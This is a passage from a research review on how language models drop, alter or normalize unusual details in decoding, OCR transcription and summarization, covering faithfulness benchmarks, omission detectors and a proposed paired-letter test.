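A model can have good reason to depart from a document that may be false. McCoy and colleagues avoided this problem by using puzzles in which a fixed rule determines the answer, so the answer's probability should not matter. One puzzle was to decode sentences written in a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet. The researchers prepared likely and unlikely sentences, and used an older model, GPT-2, to check that the coded versions were about equally probable. They also asked GPT-4 to put reversed sentences back in order and to translate from Pig Latin, a word game that moves the start of each word to its end and adds "ay".

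In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) later repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to work through a problem before answering.

| Task | Model | Correct when the answer is likely | Correct when the answer is unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode the cipher | GPT-4 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the word order | GPT-4 | 97% | 53% |
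| Translate from Pig Latin | GPT-4 | 83% | 28% |
| Decode the cipher | o1-preview | 92% | 47% |

On the cipher, o1-preview was far more accurate than GPT-4 on both likely and unlikely sentences, but its accuracy was 45 percentage points lower on the unlikely ones, compared with 38 points lower for GPT-4. GPT-4's drop may be smaller only because its accuracy on unlikely sentences could not have fallen much further.

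Many of the unlikely sentences are close to nonsense and stranger than almost anything in a real letter. A more realistic test changed only one word in an ordinary sentence. GPT-4 decoded "owl" as "own" in the sentence "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" It also decoded "otters" as "others" and "beige" as "big". Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the ordinary version of a sentence more often than the correct one.

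The changed words look like typos, so the models may have been correcting what seemed to be mistakes. McCoy and colleagues mention that McKenzie and colleagues had earlier found that models often fixed a typo even when told to repeat the sentence. But the models' errors with less familiar ciphers are harder to explain as corrections. When the cipher shifted letters by 10 places, GPT-4's outputs often had almost nothing to do with the input. For one sentence about a university professor, it wrote the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. This fits the prediction that a model relies more on its prior when it has trouble reading the input.

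A model can also find a task difficult even when it answers correctly. o1-preview wrote more hidden reasoning before unlikely answers than before likely ones. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either each word's first letter or its second, but it used much more reasoning for the second-letter version, which is less common. A model with enough time to reason may therefore keep an unusual detail that it would lose if it had to answer immediately.

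o1-preview dates from September 2024, and much stronger reasoning models have followed. Given how well o3-mini and o4-mini did in Emura and Sugawara's test, the effect may now be rare in easy tasks, which would make the percentages in the table a poor guide to current models.

Improbable text can also be easy to copy. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, gave 11 open models lists of random numbers with 20 decimal places each and asked for code that contained every number. With 100 numbers, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b copied the whole list correctly in every run. With 300 or 500 numbers, no model copied the whole list in 4,400 attempts. On average, gpt-oss-120b copied 74% of the numbers when there were 300 and 36% when there were 500.

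The numbers were equally random in every list, so the length of the list must have caused the drop. A limit on how much the models could write may be part of the reason, since even the best attempts at 500 numbers contained only about 270. But more than half of the attempts at that length contained none of the numbers, which a simple cut-off wouldn't explain. If the documents with the most odd details are also the longest, a model may lose more of those details because of the length, and researchers could wrongly blame the oddness.

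### Reading random and scrambled text

Transcribing a page, like decoding a cipher, has a single right answer, but it is closer to everyday work. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of a page into text. Conventional OCR systems mostly identify the shapes of characters. Newer systems use a vision-language model, a language model that also takes in images, to write out the page one piece at a time. The output can therefore depend on which words are likely as well as on what the page shows.

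*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) compares how these systems read ordinary text and random text, whose words can't be guessed from context. On ordinary text, the newer systems were about 97% to 98% precise. On random text, precision fell by 51% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, 60% for HunyuanOCR and 68% for the smallest setting of DeepSeek-OCR. It fell by only 4.9%, to 89.5%, for PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional system.

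Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, ran a similar test in Ancient Greek and Arabic. They scrambled either the order of the words or the characters inside them, and made clean images of the scrambled text. They scored each system by its character error rate, which is roughly the number of wrong, missing or extra characters per 100. Scrambling the characters raised the median rate of five vision-language models by 13 to 42 percentage points in Greek and by 11 to 26 points in Arabic. For two conventional systems, the increase was 3 to 6 points in both languages.

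Scrambling the word order made very little difference. The largest increase for any vision-language model was 1.7 points. This suggests that models are much more likely to mistranscribe unusual strings of letters than unusual combinations of ordinary words. A model reading a scan of the patient's letter would be more likely to get "nesh" wrong than "cold water burns my hands".

But a model that outputs a fluent wrong word may still have used the image. Karamolegkou and colleagues compared the probability of each piece of Greek output with and without the image. In olmOCR, wrong but real words depended less on the image than confusions between similar letters did, while in Qwen3-VL-8B they depended on it more. The researchers also note that the models might be bad at reading unfamiliar strings of characters, which would raise the error rate even if they never replaced a strange word with a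 likelier one.

The same study shows that expectations can help or harm transcription. The researchers asked a language model to correct the transcriptions without seeing the images. Its corrections significantly improved the Greek transcriptions from four of seven systems but made the Arabic transcriptions from six of seven worse. A corrector needs information about which errors are likely in the particular material, as the theory in the previous section predicts.

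### Reading real historical documents

On real pages, the newer systems often make fewer errors overall. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, with TrOCR, a neural network built specifically for OCR. The test set was about 10,000 lines of English print, mostly from the eighteenth century, and the researchers had trained both systems on transcriptions that kept the original spelling. Qwen's character error rate was 0.60% and TrOCR's was 1.05%. Poor scans also affected Qwen less.

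Qwen still modernized some spellings, turning "Antient" into "Ancient" and "imploy" into "employ". Most of TrOCR's changes split joined letters, such as "æ" into "ae". The two systems normalized text at similar rates overall and differed mainly in what they changed. Qwen also occasionally altered the meaning, reading "rigorously enforced" as "merely enforced", which is nearly the opposite.

Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, found similar errors in transcriptions of 175 mostly typewritten pages from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. They told every model that accepted free-form prompts to preserve the spelling and not to invent missing text. The best vision-language model had a median character error rate of 1.7%, compared with 5.7% for the best conventional system. But it corrected the misspelling "avejas" (for "abejas", bees) and left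 another, "permamentes", unchanged. Surya, another of the newer systems, corrected Spanish spelling less often but tended to read unclear Spanish words as English ones. The words a model treats as likely evidently depend on the text it learned from.

More seriously, some models changed the names of people and countries, even where the page was clearly legible, and added names to lists. Investigators use this archive to trace human rights abuses, so names are among its most important contents. Such changes barely affect the character error rate. Replacing an eight-letter surname on a 2,000-character page adds at most 0.4 percentage points. Gardella and colleagues didn't count these errors, so their study shows that models can change legible names but not how often they do.

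A transcription of a medieval lawsuit replaced a specific detail with a general one. Isom (2025), in *An HTR-LLM Workflow for High-Accuracy Transcription and Analysis*, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a specialized handwriting reader to transcribe abbreviated Latin court records. One lawsuit concerned the detention of a single bullock, "unius boviculi", but the finished transcription had "bonorum", meaning goods. A historian searching the transcriptions for cattle would miss the case. Because this is one error in heavily abbreviated handwriting, it can't show that rare nouns are especially likely to be transcribed wrongly.

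### From copying to summarizing

A model asked to copy a text should keep everything, so its errors can't come from sensibly judging a detail unimportant. Two explanations from the previous section remain. The model may misread the text as something more likely, or it may correct what looks like a mistake. The changed words in the cipher test fit both explanations. Errors in copying random text fit misreading better, because random text has no obvious correct version to restore.

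When summarizing, a model also chooses what to include, which could make it lose unusual details more or less often. A model that has trouble reproducing "cold water burns my hands" can leave the sentence out, and the summary will still read well. But a model that judges importance well may include the symptom because it is surprising. Copying tests can't show which effect is larger.

Typed text is also much easier to read than a cipher or a scrambled page. For replaced facts in summaries of clean text, the 4% to 7% in ClashEval is probably a better guide than the gaps of 38 points or more in the puzzles. However, ClashEval tested 2024 models on answering questions and did not measure omissions.

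When the source is a scan, transcription errors carry over into the summary. If an OCR system reads "nesh" as "fresh", the summary may say that the patient has always been fresh. A faithfulness check that compares the summary with the transcribed text will miss this error.

A more direct test would repeat the biography experiment with current models and count omissions as well as replacements. Researchers could also write pairs of letters in which cold water either burns the patient's hands or makes them ache, and record whether each summary keeps, changes or drops the symptom. Equal results would be hard to interpret because burning is the more important symptom, so a good summarizer should keep it more often than aching. A model that kept both equally often might still tend to lose unlikely details, with the importance of the burning offsetting that tendency.

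## What faithfulness benchmarks measure and what they miss

Researchers usually compare summarization models on a benchmark, a fixed set of sources and a fixed method of scoring the summaries. Most well-known benchmarks check whether the source supports what a summary contains. They check much less thoroughly for what the summary leaves out, so a model could drop many unusual details and still score well.

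### How a summary gets its score

In claim-based scoring, a program splits the summary into short claims, compares each one with the source, and labels it supported or unsupported. The score is the share of claims labeled supported.

The invented summary of the patient's letter makes about six claims: her joints are stable, she sleeps well, she takes 15 mg of methotrexate, she takes it daily, she has always felt the cold, and her group likes the video appointments. Only "daily" is unsupported, so the summary scores five out of six, or 83%. If it gave the right schedule, it would score 100% even though it leaves out her burning hands.

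Suppose a longer source contains 20 relevant facts, two of them unusual, and the summary accurately states eight of the ordinary facts and nothing else. Its faithfulness is 100% because the source supports every claim. Its coverage is 40% overall, 44% for the ordinary facts (8 of 18) and zero for the unusual ones.

A summarizer that picked eight facts at random would miss both unusual ones about 35% of the time, so one such summary isn't evidence of selective loss. The same pattern across dozens of sources would be strong evidence, but the faithfulness score would still be 100%.

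Some benchmarks pass a summary only if every claim in it is supported. This is stricter about errors, but it also favours summaries that make fewer claims. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a summary with eight claims passes 85% of the time and one with 20 claims passes 67% of the time. A model that tends to get unusual details wrong could therefore improve its score by leaving them out.

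### Vectara's leaderboard and FACTS Grounding

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting unsupported content, or "hallucinations", relaunched its hallucination leaderboard, a public ranking of models, in late 2025. Each model summarizes more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, the pieces of text that models process. Vectara instructs the model to use only the article, keep the summary under 20% of the article's length and maintain the tone. Vectara's own detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.

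At the relaunch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. The stronger models may have had higher rates because they drew more inferences or included more facts, but a hallucination rate can't distinguish between these. Vectara also reports the average length of each model's summaries and the share of articles it agreed to summarize. Neither figure shows which facts the model kept, and Vectara doesn't score tone even though the instructions mention it.

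*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes the company's second leaderboard, where a language model judges the outputs using examples of hallucinations that people have marked in other texts. This may make the judge more accurate, but the leaderboard is still a test of faithfulness.

FACTS Grounding, from Google, uses more varied requests. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its second version, in which people wrote requests to summarize, rewrite or answer questions about a document, and the model must answer from the document alone. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge each answer separately, and an answer passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support. The judges also fail answers that don't sufficiently address the request. In one example, a user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages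 of wind energy, and the model answers only that it is renewable and clean but has some challenges.

This is only a coarse check for omissions. A detailed summary of the patient's letter that left out one symptom would probably pass. The people who wrote the requests also had instructions to avoid questions about tone or the author's intent, so the benchmark is unlikely to show whether models preserve a writer's voice.

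When the benchmark launched, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, ahead of GPT-5 at 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 62.1%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. Stronger models have come out since.

### Scoring coverage as well

Another test in the FACTS suite, which asks questions about images, shows how much a coverage score can matter. For each question, people listed the relevant facts and marked the essential ones. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of its answers, compared with 57.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on coverage, at 68.4% to GPT-5's 59.9%. A benchmark for summaries could use the same kind of list and also mark which facts are unusual.

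In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) measured both coverage and errors. They gave five models, including GPT-4o, between two and ten news articles or conversations and asked for the main points about a subtopic. With more documents, the models covered a smaller share of the points on the reference list, with drops of up to 33% in one version of the task. But the share of output points that matched nothing on the list changed by only about 5 percentage points for most models. A test that counted only those errors would have missed most of the decline in coverage.

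The researchers examined more than 700 of the models' points by hand and found that many of the errors were overly generic statements, such as paraphrases of the topic. This resembles normalization, but the documents came from collections designed to repeat each point several times, so the study provides little evidence about details mentioned only once.

Methods that improve faithfulness may also change what a summary covers. In *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, Wang, Wang and Xu (2026) generated several summaries of each source, pooled their sentences and selected those that scored best for relevance, support and lack of repetition. For one model summarizing groups of news articles, a measure of support rose from 63 to 85, but the summaries overlapped less with human-written ones.

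The lower overlap could mean that the method dropped content people had included, or only that it used different wording. Human raters found the selected summaries more relevant, which fits the second explanation better. But the relevance score favours sentences representative of the source, which could count against a detail mentioned once.

Human-written summaries are also an imperfect standard for unusual content. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, count an omission only when something in the human summary is missing from the model's. Their score also falls when a model includes source content that the human left out. If a human summarizer had overlooked the burning hands, a model that mentioned them would score lower.

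Current models still seem to trail people on content. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on material ranging from science news to European law. Raters who didn't know where each summary came from preferred the human one to a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases.

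On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. The human summaries were shorter relative to their sources, so greater length doesn't explain their higher informativeness ratings. However, these ratings don't show which details the models left out, or whether those details were unusual.

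The researchers also found that checking claims only against the source can penalize useful context. On science news, human summaries scored below the models' average under this rule, but their scores recovered when the checks allowed outside evidence. Similarly, a summary that kept "nesh" and explained it for a doctor from abroad could lose marks because the definition isn't in the letter.

| Benchmark or study | Scores omissions? | Divides results by |
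|---|---|---|
| Vectara's leaderboard | No | Subject, complexity and length of article |
| FACTS Grounding | Only answers that barely address the request | Model |
| Belem and colleagues | Yes, against a list of points | Number of documents; news or conversation |
| Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues | Partly, through ratings of informativeness | Collection of texts; language |

None of these benchmarks divides its results by how typical the source or the detail is. Vectara's comes closest by dividing its results by the complexity of the article. Models hallucinated more on complex articles, such as an electronics manual, than on simple ones, such as an account of panic attacks. But complex text can be typical of its kind, and the figures don't cover omissions. Cheng and colleagues suggest studying whether rare facts are harder for models, but only for their tests of remembered knowledge and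 web search.

### How reliable the judges are

Developers usually validate an automatic judge by comparing it with human raters. *Averaging Bias* gives reason to doubt the human labels too. In principle, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but raters often give a single label to the whole summary and may go by their overall impression.

To test this, the researchers had five language models judge every sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks. They combined the judgments for each summary by taking either the lowest or the average. For a three-sentence summary with one error, the lowest is 0 and the average is 0.67. The average correlated better with the human labels for all five models on two of the benchmarks, and for three of the five models on the other two.

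The correlations aren't conclusive on their own, because a model that wrongly flags a sentence distorts the lowest judgment more than the average. The researchers therefore estimated the models' error rates and found them low enough for the comparison to be valid. They also checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had labelled faithful, and found that 61 were unfaithful.

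Raters with this habit could easily miss a change to one unusual detail. If a summary of the patient's letter is right except for the word "daily", they may well accept it. To measure selective loss, researchers should ask raters about each detail separately.

The judges in FACTS Grounding also disagree with people fairly often. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 answers that people had rated. Judging by the published rates, people found unsupported content in 68 of the answers. GPT-5 caught 46 of these and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33. GPT-5 also rejected 69 of the 252 answers that people had accepted. A judge that accepted everything would have agreed with people more often than either model did, though it would have caught no errors. In some of the disagreements, GPT-5 may have noticed errors that the raters overlooked.

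With this many disagreements, a judge could hide a small difference in how well models keep unusual and ordinary details, or create the appearance of one. A judge that tends to misread unlikely statements, as models did in some of the puzzles and transcription tests, might reject an accurate summary of an odd detail. None of these studies compared judges' accuracy on unusual and ordinary claims.

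### Finding what a summary left out

An omission detector has to work out what belongs in a summary before it can find what is missing. Lin and colleagues built OmitEHR for summaries of hospital stays, where clinicians' reviews tend to find more omissions than unsupported statements. It learns what matters from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use:

1. A language model compares each sentence in the old hospital notes with the clinician's summary and records whether the summary reflects it.
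2. A smaller model learns to predict, from a sentence and its context, the probability that a clinician would include its content.
3. For a new summary written by a language model, the system ranks the sentences in the notes by this probability and keeps the top 100.
4. A language model checks those 100 sentences against the summary. The system reports the ones whose content is missing.

Lin and colleagues ran this method on 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. About a quarter of the top-ranked sentences had no counterpart in the summaries. For 24 of the 25 summaries, both clinicians reviewing the results agreed that at least one of the ten highest-ranked omissions was clinically meaningful. When a language model judged importance instead of the trained model, they agreed on this for only 12. But the reviewers saw no decoys, such as sentences that the summary already covered, so it isn't clear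 how often they would have confirmed a false alarm.

A system like this wouldn't necessarily undervalue rare findings, because it estimates how often clinicians include something when it appears in the notes, not how often it appears. A routine statement that all other systems are normal may be in most patients' notes but hardly any summaries, so it should get a low score. If burning hands appeared in the notes of 5 out of 5,000 patients and clinicians mentioned them in 4 of those 5 patients' summaries, the right score would be 0.8.

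The training set had 3,500 hospital stays, so it would contain only three or four examples of such a symptom. The score would then depend mostly on similar sentences, perhaps about ordinary tingling or cold hands. If past clinicians had failed to recognize the symptom and left it out, the system would learn to leave it out too. Under the labelling instructions, a sentence can be "clinically true and important" and still get the lowest label, because the label records only whether the sentence supports something in the old summary.

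The system checks only the 100 top-ranked sentences, so it could also miss rare findings. On stays that it had not trained on, the top 100 included an average of only 52% of the sentences that the clinicians' summaries reflected directly or indirectly.

Lin and colleagues don't report a comparison of rare and common findings. They measured how many of the reported omissions were real, but not how many real omissions the system missed, because clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences for each stay. Researchers could measure missed omissions without that reading by adding an important finding to real notes, leaving it out of the summary and recording whether the system reports the omission. If the system reported omissions of rare findings less often than omissions of equally important common ones, it would be undervaluing rare findings.

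Other detectors define importance differently. Lin and colleagues describe MED-OMIT, which weights each missing fact by its effect on a simulated diagnosis. This should give the burning hands a high weight, provided that the model making the diagnosis can link them to fish poisoning. CARE relies on language models to rate the importance of every sentence.

*Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a less resource-intensive method. It represents text as lists of numbers that reflect meaning, and uses anomaly detection to find parts of the source that the summary doesn't cover. An odd symptom should stand out if the summary contains nothing like it, but so should a trivial oddity, because the method doesn't estimate medical importance.

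### A test that would measure selective loss

A benchmark for selective loss could use pairs of letters that differ in only one detail, like the pair about burning and aching hands, but the two details should matter equally. For example, a patient might write in one letter that penicillin gives her hives, and in the other that paracetamol does. Far more people report an allergy to penicillin, but a doctor would want to know about either. The detail should appear in the same place and the same number of times in both letters.

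Before generating any summaries, the researchers would ask doctors to rate how important each detail is, and keep only the pairs with equal ratings.

The researchers would then measure how unexpected each detail is by its surprisal, given the preceding text of the letter. They should add up the surprisal of the whole sentence, because "paracetamol" is a common word and the surprise may only come at "hives". Averaging over several open models would make the result less dependent on any one model's training. Recording how common the words are would also help to avoid mistaking rare words for unusual details.

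Each model would summarize both letters at several lengths. A one-line summary would lose almost every detail and a very long one would keep almost all of them, so any selective loss should be easiest to see at intermediate lengths. Raters would record whether each summary keeps the detail, makes it vaguer ("a drug allergy"), changes it or drops it. They should not know which details the researchers consider unusual.

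The test would need to be fairly large. Suppose a model loses 10% of the ordinary details and 15% of the unusual ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none, the number of letters needed in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.85)}{(0.15 - 0.10)^2} \approx 680.$$

That is 1,360 letters in total if the researchers treat the two groups as unrelated. Analysing the letters as pairs can reduce the number. Suppose the model loses only the unusual detail in 8% of pairs, only the ordinary one in 3%, and both in 7%. The overall rates are still 15% and 10%, but about 340 pairs (680 letters) would be enough. Pairing helps here because a model that loses the detail from one letter is more likely to lose it from the other, and it would not help if the losses were unrelated.

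Better models require larger tests. If a model lost 2% of the ordinary details and 3% of the unusual ones, an unpaired test would need about 3,800 letters in each group to detect the difference. The details would also have to vary widely, since thousands of letters about drug allergies would only show how models treat drug allergies. Generating more summaries of the same letters would improve the estimate for those letters but wouldn't replace new letters. Vectara already runs each model on more than 7,700 articles, so generating the summaries should be practical. Writing the pairs and having experts rate them would probably be most of the work.

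## Which parts of the source reach the summary

Several research groups have compared real documents with models' summaries of them and recorded which details remained. These sources are more realistic than ciphers or altered biographies, but the results are harder to interpret, because a detail's position, frequency and clarity could affect whether a model keeps it, as well as how unusual it is.

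### Shrinking the summary to see what goes first

A ten-word summary has to leave out almost everything, so whatever remains is probably what the model treats as most important. Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, used this idea to study 13 models. They asked for summaries of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The sources were 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 literature reviews from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. They then traced which information survived at each length:

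1. GPT-4o read a sample of the summaries and wrote questions that they answered, such as which condition a trial treated. The researchers merged questions with the same meaning, leaving 10 to 21 for each kind of document.
2. A smaller model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into separate claims.
3. Another model checked how many of those claims each summary supported.

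If an answer contains six claims and the 50-word summary supports three of them, the question scores 0.5 at that length. Each question's average covers only the documents that answer it.

In the clinical trials, the models kept the focus of the study and the condition treated even in ten-word summaries. They mostly included the study design and the statistical significance of the results only in summaries of 100 words or more. Only 40% of the abstracts discussed biological markers and 26% discussed adverse effects, but the models consistently mentioned these topics when the abstracts did. Trienes and colleagues conclude that models don't simply favour information that is common in a genre.

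This is mild evidence against selective loss, but "rare" here means a topic that few abstracts discuss, not an unusual detail within a topic. A trial that reports mild nausea and one that reports green urine both answer the question about adverse effects. The method is also poorly suited to one-off details because the researchers took the questions from summaries and asked for ones that most documents of a given kind could answer. A detail that the models always dropped would never have prompted a question of its own.

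The individual claims, about 89,000 across the four collections, could be more useful. Researchers could calculate the surprisal of each claim and check whether the surprising ones disappear sooner as the summaries get shorter. Comparing claims that answer the same question would keep their importance at least roughly equal.

When a model summarized the same document five times, it included similar information each time. Agreement was about 0.80 for the clinical trials and 0.75 for the other documents, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was slightly lower for longer summaries. The researchers suspect that each document has some less important information that a model may or may not include. An unusual detail of this kind could appear in one summary but not the next.

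Asking a model what it considers important doesn't seem to help predict what it will keep in a summary. The models' ratings of how important the questions were did not match what they kept, and what they kept correlated only weakly with human experts' ratings.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters to an LLM?*, applied a similar method to single words. Seven models each wrote ten summaries, of 10 to 100 words, for each of 3,000 news articles, 819 chat conversations and 100 French call-centre dialogues. They scored a word's importance as the share of the ten summaries that contain it.

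About half of the words that appeared in any summary scored only 0.1, and 6% to 8% scored 0.8 or more. Names and central events scored highest. The models' rankings of words were more like one another than like those from older methods, such as counting how often each word occurs in the document. Rankings based on human summaries fell in between. So models don't just repeat what the source repeats, and a detail mentioned once may still reach the summary.

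Names also scored high. Models keep surnames even though they are often hard to predict from the text before them, so high surprisal alone doesn't make a word likely to be lost. However, names are a very common kind of content in news and conversation, and Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how predictable each word was. Counting words also doesn't distinguish omission from normalization. If a summary changed "nesh" to "sensitive to cold", "nesh" would score zero, just as it would if the summary left out the whole sentence.

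Zhou and colleagues then trained small networks to predict the scores from a model's internal activity as it processed the document. Predictions from the middle to late layers were the most accurate, and clearly better than predictions from copies of the model with random weights. This suggests that a model largely determines what is important before it starts writing. The same technique, applied to pairs of letters like those proposed in the previous section, might show whether the model gave a lost detail little importance before writing or lost it while writing.

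### Scientific findings without their limits

A scientific claim usually comes with limits, such as whom the researchers studied, for how long and at what dose. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested whether summaries keep these limits. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most summarized one of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 summarized full medical articles.

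They classed a text as making a generalized claim if it did any of three things:

- described a result as true of a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective", instead of a specific group
- reported a result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people in the study
- recommended an action.

One abstract reported that dulaglutide, taken once a week at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for improving blood sugar control in these patients. The summary left out the doses, the duration and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it added the claim that the drug is safe.

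Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 made a generalized claim. The summaries of the same abstracts did so more often, especially when the prompt asked for accuracy:

| Model | Generalized claims, simple request | Generalized claims, request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 of 100 | 56 of 100 |
| DeepSeek | 46 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
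| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 of 100 | 24 of 100 |

The changes mostly made claims broader. Given the simple request, ChatGPT-4o broadened the claims in 48 of the 80 abstracts that had made only limited ones, but it narrowed the claims in 3 of the 20 that had made a generalized one. If these were careless errors, the two rates should have been more similar.

Across all the models, asking them not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized claim. Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might make it more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can make them think of it. A simpler explanation could be that the request made the summaries longer. A single generalized claim is enough for a summary to count, and a longer summary has more chances to include one.

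The researchers also compared models with experts who summarize medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for clinicians. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. In summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, the odds of a generalized claim were 4.85 times as high as in the experts' summaries. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained such a claim, that odds ratio would mean about 68% of the models' summaries did, which is a little over twice the share, not nearly five times.

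In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, so using their wording as the limit makes any broader phrasing count as an error. The objection has some merit. For the four older models, the number of overgeneralized summaries equaled the number that changed a claim from the past tense to the present, which may be a small change in meaning. With the simple request, these models turned a description into a recommendation, probably the most dangerous change, in only 1.5% to 3% of summaries. But the experts were also free to rephrase, and their summaries stayed closer to the articles.

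Peters and Chin-Yee didn't compare these limits with equally important content of other kinds, so they didn't measure selective loss. Their finding looks more like normalization, because a specific statement turns into a stock phrase such as "an effective and safe treatment option". But what counts as usual depends on the collection. Since 80% of the medical abstracts made only limited claims, the models moved away from the normal style of an abstract, presumably towards that of more general writing.

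Peters and Chin-Yee tested their newest models in March 2025, and most of those overgeneralized more than the older ones. That trend may not have continued since. Results also differed widely between companies' models. Claude's summaries were not significantly more general than the abstracts, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet made generalized claims in 40 of its 100 summaries.

### When the dull details go missing

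In financial documents, models may drop routine details rather than unusual ones. In FutureSearch's *How to Summarize Earnings Releases with AI Without Missing What Matters*, an investor who used models to summarize companies' results found that the models kept information that seemed interesting but missed boring details the investor would have kept. To find out which details mattered, the investor compared high-quality forecasts with summaries of earnings releases from every company in the S&P 500.

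This is one person's experience, but it fits the theory that a summarizer should favour what the reader doesn't expect. If the ordinary details mattered just as much, the selective loss in these summaries would be negative, meaning the models would have lost ordinary details more often than unusual ones.

Company filings would be a good place to measure whether summaries keep unusual details, because many firms list the same risks in similar words and a risk that only one firm faces should be easy to find. LeCompte's *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text* describes a study by Grieser, Cookson and colleagues of what four models leave out and add when they summarize the risk disclosures and earnings calls of S&P 500 firms. Counting both kinds of error is useful because a summary that dropped a firm's one unusual risk and added a standard one would make the firm look more like its competitors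 than it is.

Different models may also lose different things. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, found that models compressing the same financial source can give different views of it. They propose generating several compressed versions and checking the original wherever they disagree. This could recover an unusual detail that only some versions keep, but not one that they all drop.

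### One summary of a thousand opinions

Summaries of public opinion provide more direct evidence, because researchers have sorted the opinions by how unusual they are. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* introduces DeliberationBank, which includes 300 opinions on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Eighteen models summarized 10 to 300 opinions at a time. A separate model then scored each summary from 0 to 1 on how well it represented each opinion.

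The models scored better than average on questions where people's views were concentrated, such as tipping, and worse on questions where views were widely spread, such as online influencers. This is expected, since a summary can cover 300 similar opinions in a few sentences.

The people described in the first section, who said their view differed from that of most Americans, took part in a closer study that collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions. One question was about tariffs and the other was about how AI changes people's lives. The researchers also used a program to find opinions with unusual content, regardless of what the people who wrote them thought of them.

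The program represents each opinion as a list of 384 numbers, so that opinions with similar meanings are close together, like towns on a map. It then calculates a *local outlier factor*, which compares how crowded an opinion's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are:

1. Find the 20 opinions nearest to this one.
2. Measure how far away they typically are. The shorter the distances, the higher the density around the opinion.
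3. Measure the density around each of the 20 neighbours in the same way.
4. Divide the neighbours' average density by the opinion's own.

An opinion in the middle of a cluster scores about 1. An opinion scores 3 if its neighbours' surroundings are three times as dense as its own. Because the method compares each opinion with its neighbours, it doesn't flag everyone in a loose cluster, such as people who hold the same view but word it in many different ways.

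For tariffs, the researchers calculated this separately among supporters, opponents and people who were neutral, and took the top 10% of each group, 108 opinions in all. For AI, they first sorted the opinions into eight topics. An opinion therefore counts as an outlier because its reasoning or experience is unusual, not because few people share its conclusion. For example, one person wrote that tariffs help restart conversations about race, and another uses AI to help brew kombucha. Because the cutoff is always 10%, every group has outliers, even if its members all wrote much the same thing.

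The table gives the difference between each group's average score and the average for everyone else:

| Group | Tariffs | AI in people's lives | Ten original questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who said their view differed from most | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 | Not measured |
| Outliers found by the program | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| Random groups of the same size as the outliers | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 |

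The random groups show that the difference in group size alone doesn't explain the gaps. The gaps were also consistent, with every model's summaries representing outliers less well by 0.031 to 0.040 across the ten original questions.

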